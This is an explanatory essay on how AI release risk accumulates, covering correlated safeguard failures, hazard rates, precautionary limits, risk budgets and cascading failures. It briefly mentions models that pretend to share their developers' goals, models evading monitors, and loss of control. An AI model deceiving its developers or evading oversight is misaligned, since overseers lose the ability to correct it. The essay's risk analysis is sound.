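A developer that keeps releasing AI models risks an accident with each one. Suppose every release has the same probability p of causing some serious harm, and the releases are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't change the odds for the others. Each release has a 1 − p chance of being safe. The chance that two are both safe is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance that n are all safe is (1 − p)^n. The cumulative risk, which is the chance that at least one release causes the harm, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

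If each release carries a 0.1 percent risk, the chance that 50 releases are all safe is 0.999^50, or about 95 percent, so the cumulative risk is about 5 percent. The cumulative risk rises to 39 percent over 500 releases and passes 50 percent at the 693rd. Multiplying the number of releases by the risk per release gives nearly the same answer while the total is small. For 500 releases it gives 50 percent, which is too high because it counts a series with two failures twice.

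Aircraft engineers have long set their standards with this arithmetic in mind. A commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. A system at that limit still has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

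People use chatbots far more often than airlines fly planes. If one answer in 100,000 is harmful, a million queries will almost certainly produce at least one harmful answer, so the expected number, 10, is more useful. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates failure rates from each model's 9,000 answers to 90 prompts, then multiplies them by the expected number of queries. Models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold or more in expected failures. For rarer dangers, the chance of at least one harmful answer is still useful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same formula to predict the chance that n queries will include one unusually likely to draw out a harmful answer.

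If the probability of disaster, p, differs between releases, the chance that all of them are safe is the product of their separate chances of being safe. Fifty releases at 0.1 percent each carry almost the same total risk as 49 harmless releases and one with a 5 percent chance of disaster. In the second case, a developer could remove the whole risk by finding and withholding the one dangerous model.

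### When releases share a cause of failure

The assumption that each release's risk is independent is harder to defend, because successive models from one company usually share much of their data, training methods and staff. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the company's training method has a hidden flaw. If it does, each release has a 1 percent chance of causing harm, and if it doesn't, every release is safe. Averaged over the two cases, the risk per release is still 0.1 percent. But the cumulative risk over 500 releases is just under 10 percent, instead of the 39 percent it would be if the risks were independent, because there is a 90 percent chance that the method has no flaw and no release can cause harm.

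The expected number of failures is still 0.5 per 500 releases, but with the hidden flaw the failures come in bunches of about five. The lower cumulative risk is therefore a real improvement when the harm is human extinction, which can happen only once, but little comfort when the harm can happen repeatedly, as with leaks of private data. The first leak may, however, reveal the flaw in time to prevent the others.

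Whatever the dependence between releases, the cumulative risk can't exceed n times p. Someone who is sure that the risk per release is at most 0.1 percent can be sure that the total for 50 releases is at most 5 percent. (This leaves aside failures that cause other failures, which can make a single accident much worse.)

### When safeguards share a weakness

Developers usually put several safeguards around a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers and watching for suspicious accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this approach defence in depth and compares it to controlling an infectious disease with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is fully effective alone.

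If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000. If the same requests defeat all three, they fail together one time in ten, and the second and third safeguards add nothing. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same comparison for ten safeguards, where the chance of joint failure is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and one in ten if the safeguards always fail together.

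When releases share causes of failure, the chance that at least one does harm is lower than if they failed independently, because the failures are concentrated in fewer cases. Shared causes have the opposite effect on a set of safeguards, which let harm through only when they all fail, because they make the safeguards more likely to fail together.

Safeguards can fail together even when separate teams build them. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini review, several teams wrote their own versions of a program so that one version could work where another failed. This improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 system* describes Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are harder than others for every version. Suppose one request in ten is hard and gets past each safeguard half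 the time, while the rest get past each safeguard about 5.6 percent of the time. Each safeguard still fails one time in ten overall, but three of them fail together about once in 80 times, roughly 13 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Someone who wants to misuse a model will also look for the hard requests, which makes the real figure worse.

Dung and Mai apply this reasoning to seven techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend. They ask which of seven conditions could make each technique fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. Three of the techniques take few extra resources to add to current training methods. These are training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. Five of the seven conditions could make all three fail.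 Techniques with different weaknesses tend to need more resources or remain untried in leading models. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than measured failures. It shows why adding a mediocre safeguard with unusual weaknesses can reduce risk more than adding a good one that shares the weaknesses of the others. An independent safeguard that fails 30 percent of the time still cuts the remaining risk by 70 percent.

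### Risks that rise or fall over time

Some dangers depend on how long a system operates as well as on how many versions its developer releases. They can be measured by the hazard rate, which is the chance of the harm in one period given that it has not happened yet. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) works through a hazard of 1 percent a month. Over a year the monthly hazards add up to 0.12, and the cumulative risk is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested this rate as an example of a limit on the existential risk each leading company may run. If three companies each ran that risk for a year, the combined risk would be about 30 percent.

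A constant hazard, however small, makes the harm practically certain in the end. A falling hazard may not. If the hazard is 1 percent in the first year and halves every year after that, the yearly hazards are 1, 0.5, 0.25 percent and so on, and they never add up to more than 2 percent. Speed matters a great deal, as these cumulative risks show:

| Hazard after a first year at 1% | 10 years | 100 years | Forever |
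|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| Falls by 1% a year | 9.2% | 47% | 63% |
| Falls by 10% a year | 6.3% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Halves every year | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The first two rows are almost the same after ten years, so people could hardly tell from a decade of experience which one described their situation.

In Gan's model of a leading AI company, the hazard rises with the capability of the company's systems and falls as safety researchers learn more. Gan divides this hazard into state hazard and step hazard. State hazard comes from operating a model of a given capability, and it builds up with every month of use. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long that takes. Slowing down therefore adds months of state hazard and doesn't reduce step hazard unless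 researchers use the extra time to make later models safer.

Gan uses the example of an 18-month period in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, the cumulative risk of losing control of AI is 75 percent. The hazard starts at about 0.5 percent a month and rises so steeply that three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months. Gan takes the 75 percent figure from the AI Futures Project's judgment, and other forecasters give much lower ones. The shape of the curve is also an assumption, but it is reasonable to worry about it. If danger grows with capability, a first year without a loss of control is only weak evidence about the risk in the next six months.

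### The time of perils

People who study existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's potential, disagree about whether the yearly risk will fall. The "time of perils" hypothesis, which the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised, holds that the risk is unusually high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The researcher Carl Shulman expects the rate of catastrophe to approach zero within a few centuries, partly because wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters, according to the EA Forum's *Time of perils*.

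Cumulative risk is easy to confuse with risk per period. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher Thorstad (2023) discusses an example from Nick Bostrom, who imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, or about 10^16 lives in all. Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad points out that this is true only if the reduction is in cumulative risk over the whole billion years. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep its risk to about two in a million per century. Many writers put the current risk at 15 to 20 percent per century, so Bostrom's tiny reduction could require making every century about 100,000 times safer. People alive today can affect the risk in their own century, but they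 probably have very little influence on the risk a million years from now.

Thorstad's companion paper, *High risk, low reward*, starts from a simple model in which every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction, r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by f × r. Survival is worth 1/r centuries on average, counting this one. Multiplying the two gives a benefit of f centuries, whatever r is. Halving a risk of 20 percent is therefore worth no more than halving a risk of 2 percent, because a more dangerous world has a shorter expected future.

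Reducing risk now is worth much more if the dangerous period, or "time of perils", is short. If the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth 0.4 centuries. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first has a 64 percent chance of surviving and good reason to spend heavily on safety, while the second will almost certainly die anyway.

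Thorstad finds the arguments for a short time of perils weak. Sagan hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but neither he nor his followers explained how wisdom would reduce the risk by the enormous factor required. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's more precise economic model, people value extra consumption less and survival more as they get richer, so they spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people worried about extinction blame new technology. Some safety technology is itself dangerous, since a machine that can deflect asteroids away from Earth can deflect them towards it. The model also assumes that societies will spend the right amount on safety, even though each country would prefer to let others pay.

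These are good objections to confidence in the hypothesis, but they don't show that it is false. Thorstad also sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for example by managing other risks. Gan includes a similar possibility in his scenario. He counts no further danger once AI surpasses the top experts, because he assumes that systems still under control can help make their successors safe. This assumption can't be taken for granted, because the dispute is about whether people can keep such systems under control.

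The case for precaution about AI doesn't depend on whether we live in a "time of perils", a period of high risk that will give way to much lower risk. Even in Thorstad's simple model, halving this century's risk of extinction is worth half a century of life for all of humanity, which would justify a large expense. The time of perils hypothesis supports the much stronger claim that reducing the risk now outweighs almost everything else.

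### What a record without accidents proves

Developers have released many AI models without a catastrophe, and people often argue from this that AI must be fairly safe. One way to estimate how much this record proves is to assume that an observer starts with no idea of the risk per release, p, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). Averaged over those values, the chance of n safe releases in a row is 1/(n + 1), which is 1/101 for 100 releases and 1/102 for 101. After 100 safe releases, the chance that the next one is also safe is therefore 1/102 divided by 1/101, or 101/102, which leaves a 1 in 102 chance that it fails.

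The chance of 200 safe releases in a row is 1/201. Dividing that by 1/101, the chance that the first 100 are safe, gives a 50.2 percent chance that the next 100 will all be safe too, and so a 49.8 percent chance of at least one failure. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result for software that runs continuously. For an observer who starts out ignorant, software that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again before its first failure. For example, the observer would need to see a billion safe hours to have even odds of a billion more.

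A uniform prior is very pessimistic, since it sets the average risk of the first release at 50 percent. Suppose the observer instead starts out as confident as if 1,000 releases had already been safe. Before seeing any record, this observer puts the chance of a failure in the next 100 releases at 9.1 percent. After seeing 100 safe releases, the figure is 8.3 percent. This is much lower than the estimate from a uniform prior, but nearly all of the difference comes from the observer's initial confidence. Littlewood and Strigini likewise conclude that a feasible amount of testing cannot justify extreme confidence without strong, well-founded prior beliefs.

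A method that uses no prior provides little more reassurance. If the true risk were 3 percent per release, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of 100 safe releases in a row. To rule out risks above 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence, the developer would need about 3,000 safe releases in a row.

All of this assumes that the next release is like the past ones. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that safe operating hours count towards a software reliability claim only if the program and its conditions of use stay exactly the same, with no updated versions. A single unnoticed failure can also undermine the conclusion. Twenty years after their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reported that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but that doubts about whether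 the tests were realistic and detected every failure then became more important. They also said they had not set a fixed numerical limit on what can be proved, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

Safety evidence can remain somewhat useful after conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving vehicle that moves to a new environment and completes 200 test scenarios there without failing. In its example, adding 1,000 safe scenarios from the old environment raises an assessor's confidence in the vehicle from 84 to 90 percent. Further evidence from the old environment makes almost no difference, because the assessor remains unsure how well that environment represents the new one. The example assumes that the new environment contains fewer difficult situations.

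For AI the change usually goes in the other direction, since each new model tends to be more capable than the last. Imagine that a developer has released 100 models that were too weak to cause a catastrophe. None would have caused one whether or not the developer's safety methods worked, so their record is no evidence about those methods. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that the methods work, and that if they don't, the first model powerful enough to cause a catastrophe has a 20 percent chance of doing so. The observer would then put the risk from that model at 10 percent, while the calculation with the uniform prior gives about 1 percent.

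The record of weaker models is more useful for smaller failures they could cause, such as giving dangerous advice or evading a monitor. If those failures become rarer as capability grows, that is some evidence that safety methods are improving. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", a way to gain evidence while limiting exposure, in which a company starts with a small deployment of self-driving vehicles and expands it as the record of safe operation grows. An AI developer could do the same by staging its releases, provided that a failure during the first stage would be small enough to survive.

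## Why a series of acceptable steps can exceed an acceptable limit

Suppose a regulator approves any AI release whose risk of causing a catastrophe is below 2 percent. A developer submits 20 models, each with a risk of 1 percent, and the regulator correctly approves them all. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 18 percent, nine times the limit for a single release.

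Thoma (2022) argues in *Time for caution* that grave risks typically build up over many acts, each too small to trigger a precautionary rule by itself. Precautionary rules appeal to people partly because they seem to prevent delay in acting against a serious danger. But such a rule takes effect only when a possible harm is both bad enough and likely enough, so a rule applied to single acts does nothing while the risk builds up. To prevent the harm, the rule has to limit what people do over time.

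Applying a limit to a whole series of steps requires more detail than precautionary rules usually contain. The Wingspread statement applies when "an activity" threatens harm, but it does not define whether the activity is one release, one company's whole series of models, or the development of AI everywhere. Someone also has to decide when the series begins and ends, and whether a risk a developer has already taken and survived still counts towards the limit.

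One of the exemptions Stefánsson examines allows a rule to overlook small differences in catastrophic risk. But every difference in a long series can be small enough to overlook.

### Why a limit over time also invites delay

Thoma also claims that a rule covering a whole series encourages its own kind of procrastination. Nobody can say exactly where a serious risk begins, so no single release seems to cross the threshold. A developer can sincerely accept that the series must stop somewhere and still have a good case for going ahead today, and will have the same case next time. Smokers who plan to quit have a similar problem, because no single cigarette does noticeable harm.

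A numerical limit is less useful when the total risk is uncertain. If the limit is 1 percent and the best estimate of the total so far is between 0.3 and 3 percent, the developer can't tell whether it has exceeded the limit.

People also tend to ignore risks that they have already run. Suppose a company sets a limit of 1 percent and makes ten releases at 0.1 percent each, which uses up the limit. Nothing goes wrong, so the company plans ten more releases, whose combined risk is again 1 percent. If it continues this way until it has made 100 releases, it will have run a total risk of 9.5 percent, even though no single plan exceeded 1 percent.

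The company's position has some merit. A risk it has survived can't hurt anyone now, and decision theorists normally advise people to ignore losses they can no longer change. The 11th release is exactly as dangerous as the first, so it seems arbitrary to permit the first and forbid the 11th.

But the company chose the limit because it judged that the whole enterprise was worth a risk of at most 1 percent. It knew then that it would probably survive the first ten releases, so surviving them gives it little reason to change its mind. It would have a good reason to set a new limit if it learned that its models were much safer or more useful than it had thought. If it restarts the count without learning anything like that, nothing limits the total risk it takes.

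### One model or the whole series

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh applies Thoma's argument to AI in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025). She is replying to *AI Survival Stories*, in which the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive AI. Scientific obstacles or a ban on the research could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. If extremely powerful AI arrives, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would.

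A ban on AI development would need worldwide agreement, but every country would gain by developing AI itself. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne therefore think a ban is more likely to follow a serious accident than careful reflection.

Vredenburgh asks whether politicians could use the precautionary principle to reach a ban by reflection after all. Each slightly more advanced model adds very little to the risk of extinction by itself, and it may bring economic growth, better public services or medical benefits. She concludes that the principle would probably require development if it were applied to one model at a time. This is slightly too strong, because a precautionary rule normally requires nothing when a risk is below its threshold. It leaves the decision to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which would favor release, so the practical result is the same. But the principle would probably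 recommend caution if it were applied to the whole series of models.

The principle doesn't determine which of these scopes is right. No choice does well under both, because they lead to opposite recommendations. A developer can cite the principle's threshold to defend the next release, and an opponent can cite the same threshold against the whole program, without either misreading it. Vredenburgh expects the outcome to depend on how far ahead politicians look, and their response to climate change makes her pessimistic.

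She is no more hopeful about waiting for an accident, which would have to be bad enough to produce a ban but not bad enough to threaten human survival. A regulator who deliberately kept safety rules weak in the hope of such an accident would also be using the victims as a mere means to protect others. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they never proposed causing or allowing accidents, only working hard for a ban once one has happened. This answers the moral objection, but survival would still depend on luck, because the accident could be too severe or not severe enough.

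On scope, Cappelen and colleagues agree with Vredenburgh about the politics, but they think someone who applied the principle ideally would impose a ban at some point, partly because each release affects later choices. Every year of development embeds AI more deeply in society and makes it harder to stop. Suppose a release has a direct risk of 0.05 percent but makes companies 10 percentage points more likely to go on to a later program with a 5 percent risk. The release then adds about 0.55 percentage points of risk in total, 11 times its direct risk.

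This is a good reply, because a regulator who judges one release at a time would still have to count part of the danger from the series. The reply is weaker when many companies are building similar models, since any one release may then hardly change what happens later.

Cappelen and colleagues also argue that the risk grows every year and must eventually exceed the permitted level, even if nobody can tell exactly when. That is true if each new model is more dangerous than the last, or if the regulator adds up the risk from every release so far. But if every release adds the same small risk and the regulator ignores the risks already taken, it will never have a reason to impose a ban.

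### When the danger jumps at an unknown point

Danger can rise abruptly. Climate scientists worry, for example, that an ice sheet could begin to disintegrate once warming passes a certain level. *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency* (Martimort and Guillouet, 2020) models this kind of tipping point. In the model, a decision-maker chooses at every moment how much of a risky activity to carry out. Each choice brings an immediate benefit and adds to the running total of activity. The disaster rate is low until that total reaches the tipping point, then jumps to a higher level and stays there. A disaster is permanent and ends all further benefits.

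Martimort and Guillouet had environmental risks in mind. In a rough translation to AI, the activity would be developing and using AI systems, and the tipping point would be the amount of that activity that makes a catastrophe much more likely.

If the decision-maker knows where the tipping point is, the best plan is to keep activity below the level with the greatest immediate benefit and reduce it further as the tipping point approaches. Once the tipping point has passed, the decision-maker raises activity to the level with the greatest immediate benefit, because in this model further activity can no longer increase the danger. A legal cap on early activity would only postpone benefits, since the plan already accounts for the danger.

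Suppose instead that the decision-maker doesn't know where the tipping point is but will notice as soon as they pass it. The best plan is still to hold back until then. The decision-maker has no reason to change the plan later, and a cap would again do more harm than good.

The result changes if the decision-maker can pass the tipping point without noticing. At the start, the decision-maker wants to keep later activity low, because this makes a long future more likely. But as the stock grows, so does the chance that the tipping point has already been passed. The decision-maker then expects a shorter future, cares more about immediate benefits, and chooses more activity than the original plan allowed. A law that caps activity for a fixed period can partly prevent this. Martimort and Guillouet give the example of Switzerland's 2017 decision to ban genetically modified crops for four years.

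Even in this case a cap isn't always worthwhile. Martimort and Guillouet prove that it is optimal when the decision-maker, without a cap, would start with high activity and reduce it as the stock grew. Decision-makers do this when the tipping point is unlikely to be close to the starting point, so that early activity looks safe. Because a cap stays fixed however large the stock becomes, the best cap expires when the decision-maker would freely choose the same level of activity.

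Doing nothing is never optimal in the model, so the best cap is always above zero. This supports AI development much less than it may seem to, because Martimort and Guillouet assume the activity would be worth carrying out even if the decision-maker had already passed the tipping point. People who think advanced AI carries an unacceptable risk of extinction reject that assumption, and the model gives them no reason to accept it.

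### Forgetting what survival has shown

In later versions of the model, the drift occurs because decision-makers lose track of evidence. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) compares two histories that lead to the same stock. In one, nearly all the activity was long ago, so a disaster would probably have happened by now if the stock had passed the tipping point. In the other, most of the activity is recent, so the absence of a disaster is almost no evidence that the stock is still below the tipping point. The best plan takes account of both the stock and what people have learned from surviving so far.

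In one numerical example, immediate benefit is greatest at an activity level of 2 per year. If people knew the tipping point was at a stock of 10, they would start at 0.59 per year, slow to 0.20, and reach it after about 25 years instead of five.

Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they have already passed the tipping point and a 10 percent chance that it lies at a stock of 10. Holding back is probably useless, so the best plan starts with activity at 1.85. But past the tipping point a disaster would usually happen within a year or two, so after five years without one, the chance that they have passed it has fallen to about 6 percent. By then the plan has cut activity to about 0.5, and the stock reaches 10 only after 18 years.

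If a series of officials each accepted the original 90 percent figure and ignored the safe years before they took office, they would keep activity at about 1.9 a year and reach a total of 10 in just over five years.

*Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, a companion paper by Guillouet and Martimort (2026), examines officials of this kind. Those who are too pessimistic do too much, because they think it is probably too late for caution to help. An early cap on their activity helps when the possible tipping point is either close enough or far enough away. If officials are too confident that the tipping point still lies ahead, they may hold back too much, and a minimum level of activity may be better than a cap.

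This kind of pessimism could also arise in AI. A developer who believes that dangerous AI is now inevitable has little reason to slow down, even if the belief is wrong. However, the model also assumes that the danger levels off after the tipping point. If each more capable AI system kept adding to the danger, restraint would still be useful past that point.

The case for caps also depends on whether decision-makers know what their predecessors did. An earlier version by Guillouet and Martimort (2024), also called *Acting in the Darkness*, shows that decision-makers who can observe past actions can follow the best plan without a cap, but those who cannot observe them act too cautiously. Since the direction of the error changes with the assumptions, this research supports keeping good records more strongly than it supports any particular cap.

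### Budgets, reviews and caps

A risk budget is a limit on the total risk of a series, divided among its parts. If the budget is 1 percent over 20 releases, equal shares allow each release a risk of 0.05 percent, or 1 in 2,000. The total stays within the budget even if the releases share causes of failure, though the totals below assume that the releases fail independently.

| Rule | Risk allowed per release | Total over 20 releases |
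|---|---|---|
| Limit of 1% on each release | 1% | 18% |
| Budget of 1%, equal shares | 0.05% | 1% |
| Budget of 1%, 18 minor and 2 major releases | 0.01% minor, 0.41% major | 1% |
| Budget of 1%, half of the remainder each time | 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on | 1% |

Unequal shares make sense when a few models are much more useful than the others, because the developer can use more of the risk budget where it brings the most benefit. Giving each release half of the remaining budget suits a series with no planned end, since the total risk never exceeds 1 percent. But this is very demanding, because the tenth release could carry a risk of only about 1 in 100,000.

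A budget solves the problem of ignored past risks if the developer counts each risk against it, whether or not anything goes wrong. If the first 12 releases use 0.06 percent each, they use 0.72 percent in total, and the remaining eight must share 0.28 percent, or 0.035 percent each. A budget makes Vredenburgh's question about scope explicit but doesn't answer it, because someone still has to choose which releases belong to the series.

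The main weakness of a risk budget is that the risks are hard to measure. A developer would need about 6,000 safe releases in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that the risk per release was below 0.05 percent. In practice the estimates would come largely from expert judgment. If the true risk per release were 0.5 percent, ten times the estimate, the total over 20 releases would be 9.5 percent. Developers would also have a motive to estimate low, since that would allow more releases. Independent assessors could correct for that motive, but they wouldn't know the true risk either. Still, a budget with poor estimates may be better than none, because it requires a developer to give a figure for each release and defend the total.

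Another way to deal with vague thresholds is to hold reviews at fixed intervals, so that nobody has to identify the release that crosses the threshold. Reviewers need to judge all the changes since the series began, not just those since the last review. A risk that grows by a tenth between reviews may look acceptable every time, yet after ten reviews it is 2.6 times as large. The interval also has to suit the pace of development, since a company that releases a model every month would release 12 between annual reviews.

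A cap set in advance limits something easier to measure than risk, such as the computing power used to train a model, the number of users in the first stage of a release, or, in some AI companies' own policies, a dangerous capability. It gives developers a clear line and leaves less room to argue that one more step makes no difference. But such quantities are imperfect measures of risk, so a cap on computing power could stop a harmless model and permit a dangerous one trained with less.

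Guillouet and Martimort suggest that independent agencies with long horizons, or laws that require officials to learn from experience, reduce the need for blunt caps. Simple early caps are more useful where officials change often and dispute the evidence, which currently seems closer to the situation in AI policy. A reasonable compromise would be a cap that expires at a scheduled review, where officials with a full record of past releases and estimated risks decide whether to renew it.

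### Dividing a budget among rivals

Keeping total risk within a limit is harder when several companies contribute to it. If four developers make the 20 releases between them and each limits its own total risk to 1 percent, the combined risk can reach nearly 4 percent. The AI Futures Project's suggested monthly limit has the same problem, because it applies to each company separately.

To keep the total risk at 1 percent, the four developers would have to share one risk budget, and every way of dividing it has drawbacks. Equal shares of 0.25 percent are simple, but they allow a company with one useful model as much risk as a company with ten. Shares based on past releases would reward the developers that had already taken the most risk.

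A government could auction the shares, as some do with pollution permits. The shares would then go to the companies that expected to profit most from them, but those profits may differ greatly from the benefit to the public. Each buyer would also gain by understating how much of the risk budget its model used, so whoever runs the scheme needs the power to inspect models and block releases. An association of the companies is unlikely to have that power.

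A national regulator could have that power, but only over developers within its reach. Cappelen and colleagues point out that a ban in Europe alone would probably do little to reduce the total danger, because the United States and China would continue. Suppose three companies share a risk budget of 1 percent while a fourth, in another country, makes five releases that each carry a 1 percent risk. The total risk is 5.9 percent, and it would still be 4.9 percent if the first three companies stopped completely. Keeping the world's total within 1 percent would require an agreement among all the countries where companies build advanced AI, and each could gain by exceeding its share.

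## How local failures can spread through connected systems

Adding up the chances of separate accidents leaves out the further failures each one may cause. If the AI model a bank uses to check payments breaks down, shops may be unable to pay their suppliers, who may then miss their own deadlines. A chain like this, in which one failure causes others in connected systems, is called a *cascade*.

A simple branching model can roughly estimate the size of a cascade. Suppose each failure directly causes m others on average. The first failure then causes an average of m failures, those cause m², and so on. Including the first failure, the expected total is 1 + m + m² + m³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − m) when m is below 1. That total is 2 at m = 0.5, 10 at m = 0.9 and 100 at m = 0.99. When m is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite in an unlimited system, but a real cascade is limited by the number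 of parts that can fail.

Because the total rises steeply near m = 1, a small increase in coupling can outweigh a large improvement in reliability. Suppose a group of companies has 100 initial failures a year and m is 0.9, for a total of 1,000 failures. Their engineers then prevent 80 percent of the initial failures, but the companies also connect their systems more closely, and m rises to 0.99. The 20 remaining initial failures now lead to a total of 2,000. Anyone who counted only initial failures would see an 80 percent drop and miss that the total had doubled.

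Experience is a poor guide to m, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes, because most cascades are small even when m is high. If the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, about 41 percent of failures at m = 0.9 cause no others. The average cascade at that level includes 10 failures, with a standard deviation of 30. Even at m = 1.2, about 69 percent of cascades die out without intervention. Several cascades in a row could therefore stay small in a system that is still capable of collapsing completely.

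Estimates of m are also too low if they omit some of the ways failures spread. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) found that counting only one type of outage makes a power grid seem further from the critical point than it is. Suppose each power failure causes 0.5 more power failures and 0.4 communications failures, and each communications failure causes 0.5 more communications failures and 0.4 power failures. An engineer who studied either network alone would find m = 0.5 and expect a total of 2 failures for each initial failure, including the initial one. For the two networks together, m is 0.9 and the total is 10. Regulators who each watch the effects of AI in only one sector could underestimate m in the same way.

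### Shared models and spare capacity

Systems that share a component can fail together without any cascade. Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to schedule operations, and each hospital's system fails on 1 percent of days. If the failures are independent, about one hospital a day has trouble, and its neighbors can take some of its patients. If the failures come from a model that all 100 share, the average is still one a day, but all 100 systems fail together on one day in 100. On those days no neighbor can help, and any cascade that follows starts from 100 failures instead of one.

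When hundreds of applications for hiring, lending and other purposes rely on one model, they all inherit its errors. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, call this a monoculture. Separate models can also fail together if they were trained on similar data, for example when several firms' trading systems all sell at once. Hacker and colleagues describe two more dangers that depend on where AI is used. On a large platform, it can spread harmful behavior, as when the chatbot Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X. In an institution such as a police force, it can turn old biases into decisions about where to send officers. Their framework helps sort risks but doesn't measure how often they occur.

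Whether a failure spreads depends heavily on spare capacity. Suppose four power lines each carry 70 megawatts and can carry up to 100. If one fails, the other three carry about 93 each and keep working. If each line normally carries 80, the other three would have to carry about 107 each after a failure, so they fail too. Both grids work normally until a line fails, so the difference between them is easy to miss. *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (2026) describes the same problem on a continental scale, where most disturbances stay local but overloads and cascades become more likely as the grid transmits more power.

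More connections can also make a system safer. If ten lines with a limit of 100 megawatts each carry 80 and one fails, the other nine carry 89 each. If two fail, the other eight carry 100 each and the grid still holds. But if three fail at once, the remaining seven would each have to carry 114, and the whole grid goes down. The larger network absorbs small shocks that would have destroyed the smaller one, and is vulnerable mainly to several failures at once, which shared software makes more likely.

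AI could use up a society's spare capacity if employers stop keeping staff who can do the work without it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an organisation may have the legal right and the technical means to switch off an AI system but no workable way to do without it. They also describe how feedback makes a cascade harder to stop. For example, a communications failure slows down emergency crews, and the delayed repairs make the failure worse. In the branching model, this feedback raises m during the cascade.

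### Measured cascades in power grids and markets

Power companies have recorded failures in enough detail to test these ideas. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) analyses 10,942 unplanned line outages that a North American utility recorded over 14 years. It groups outages less than an hour apart into one cascade, and outages within a minute of each other into one generation of that cascade. Of the resulting 6,687 cascades, 84 percent ended after the first generation.

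The longer a cascade lasted, the more likely it was to continue. In *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, Dobson (2018) later fitted a curve to the number of generations in the same data. The curve implies that a cascade has about a 17 percent chance of continuing after its first generation, 38 percent after its second, 52 percent after its third and 80 percent after its ninth. A constant m as low as the first figure suggests would not produce such long cascades. Cascades with at least ten generations made up about 0.5 percent of the total but 3.7 percent of those during storms. Storms may therefore explain part of the increase in the chance of continuing, since a long cascade is more likely to have started in one.

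The failures often jumped long distances. In 60 percent of cases, the next generation of failures was not on the same line or a neighboring one, and half of the jumps covered more than 100 miles. Isolating the area around the first failure often would not have contained the cascade. Some of these sequences may not be true cascades, though, because a storm can bring down two distant lines within an hour without one failure causing the other.

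Equipment that protects one part of a power grid can spread a failure to the rest. As Hurricane Fiona approached Puerto Rico in September 2022, outages spread from less than half of the system to all of it within ten minutes, before the storm made landfall. According to *Quantifying cascading power outages during climate extremes considering renewable energy integration* (2024), an imbalance in the grid had caused power plants to disconnect for their own protection, which destabilised the whole system.

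An expert panel found no single cause for the blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal, according to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators. Gaps in voltage control, oscillations and disconnecting generators combined to push voltages up quickly, and more generators then disconnected. The cascade took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Grid operators restored power in 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

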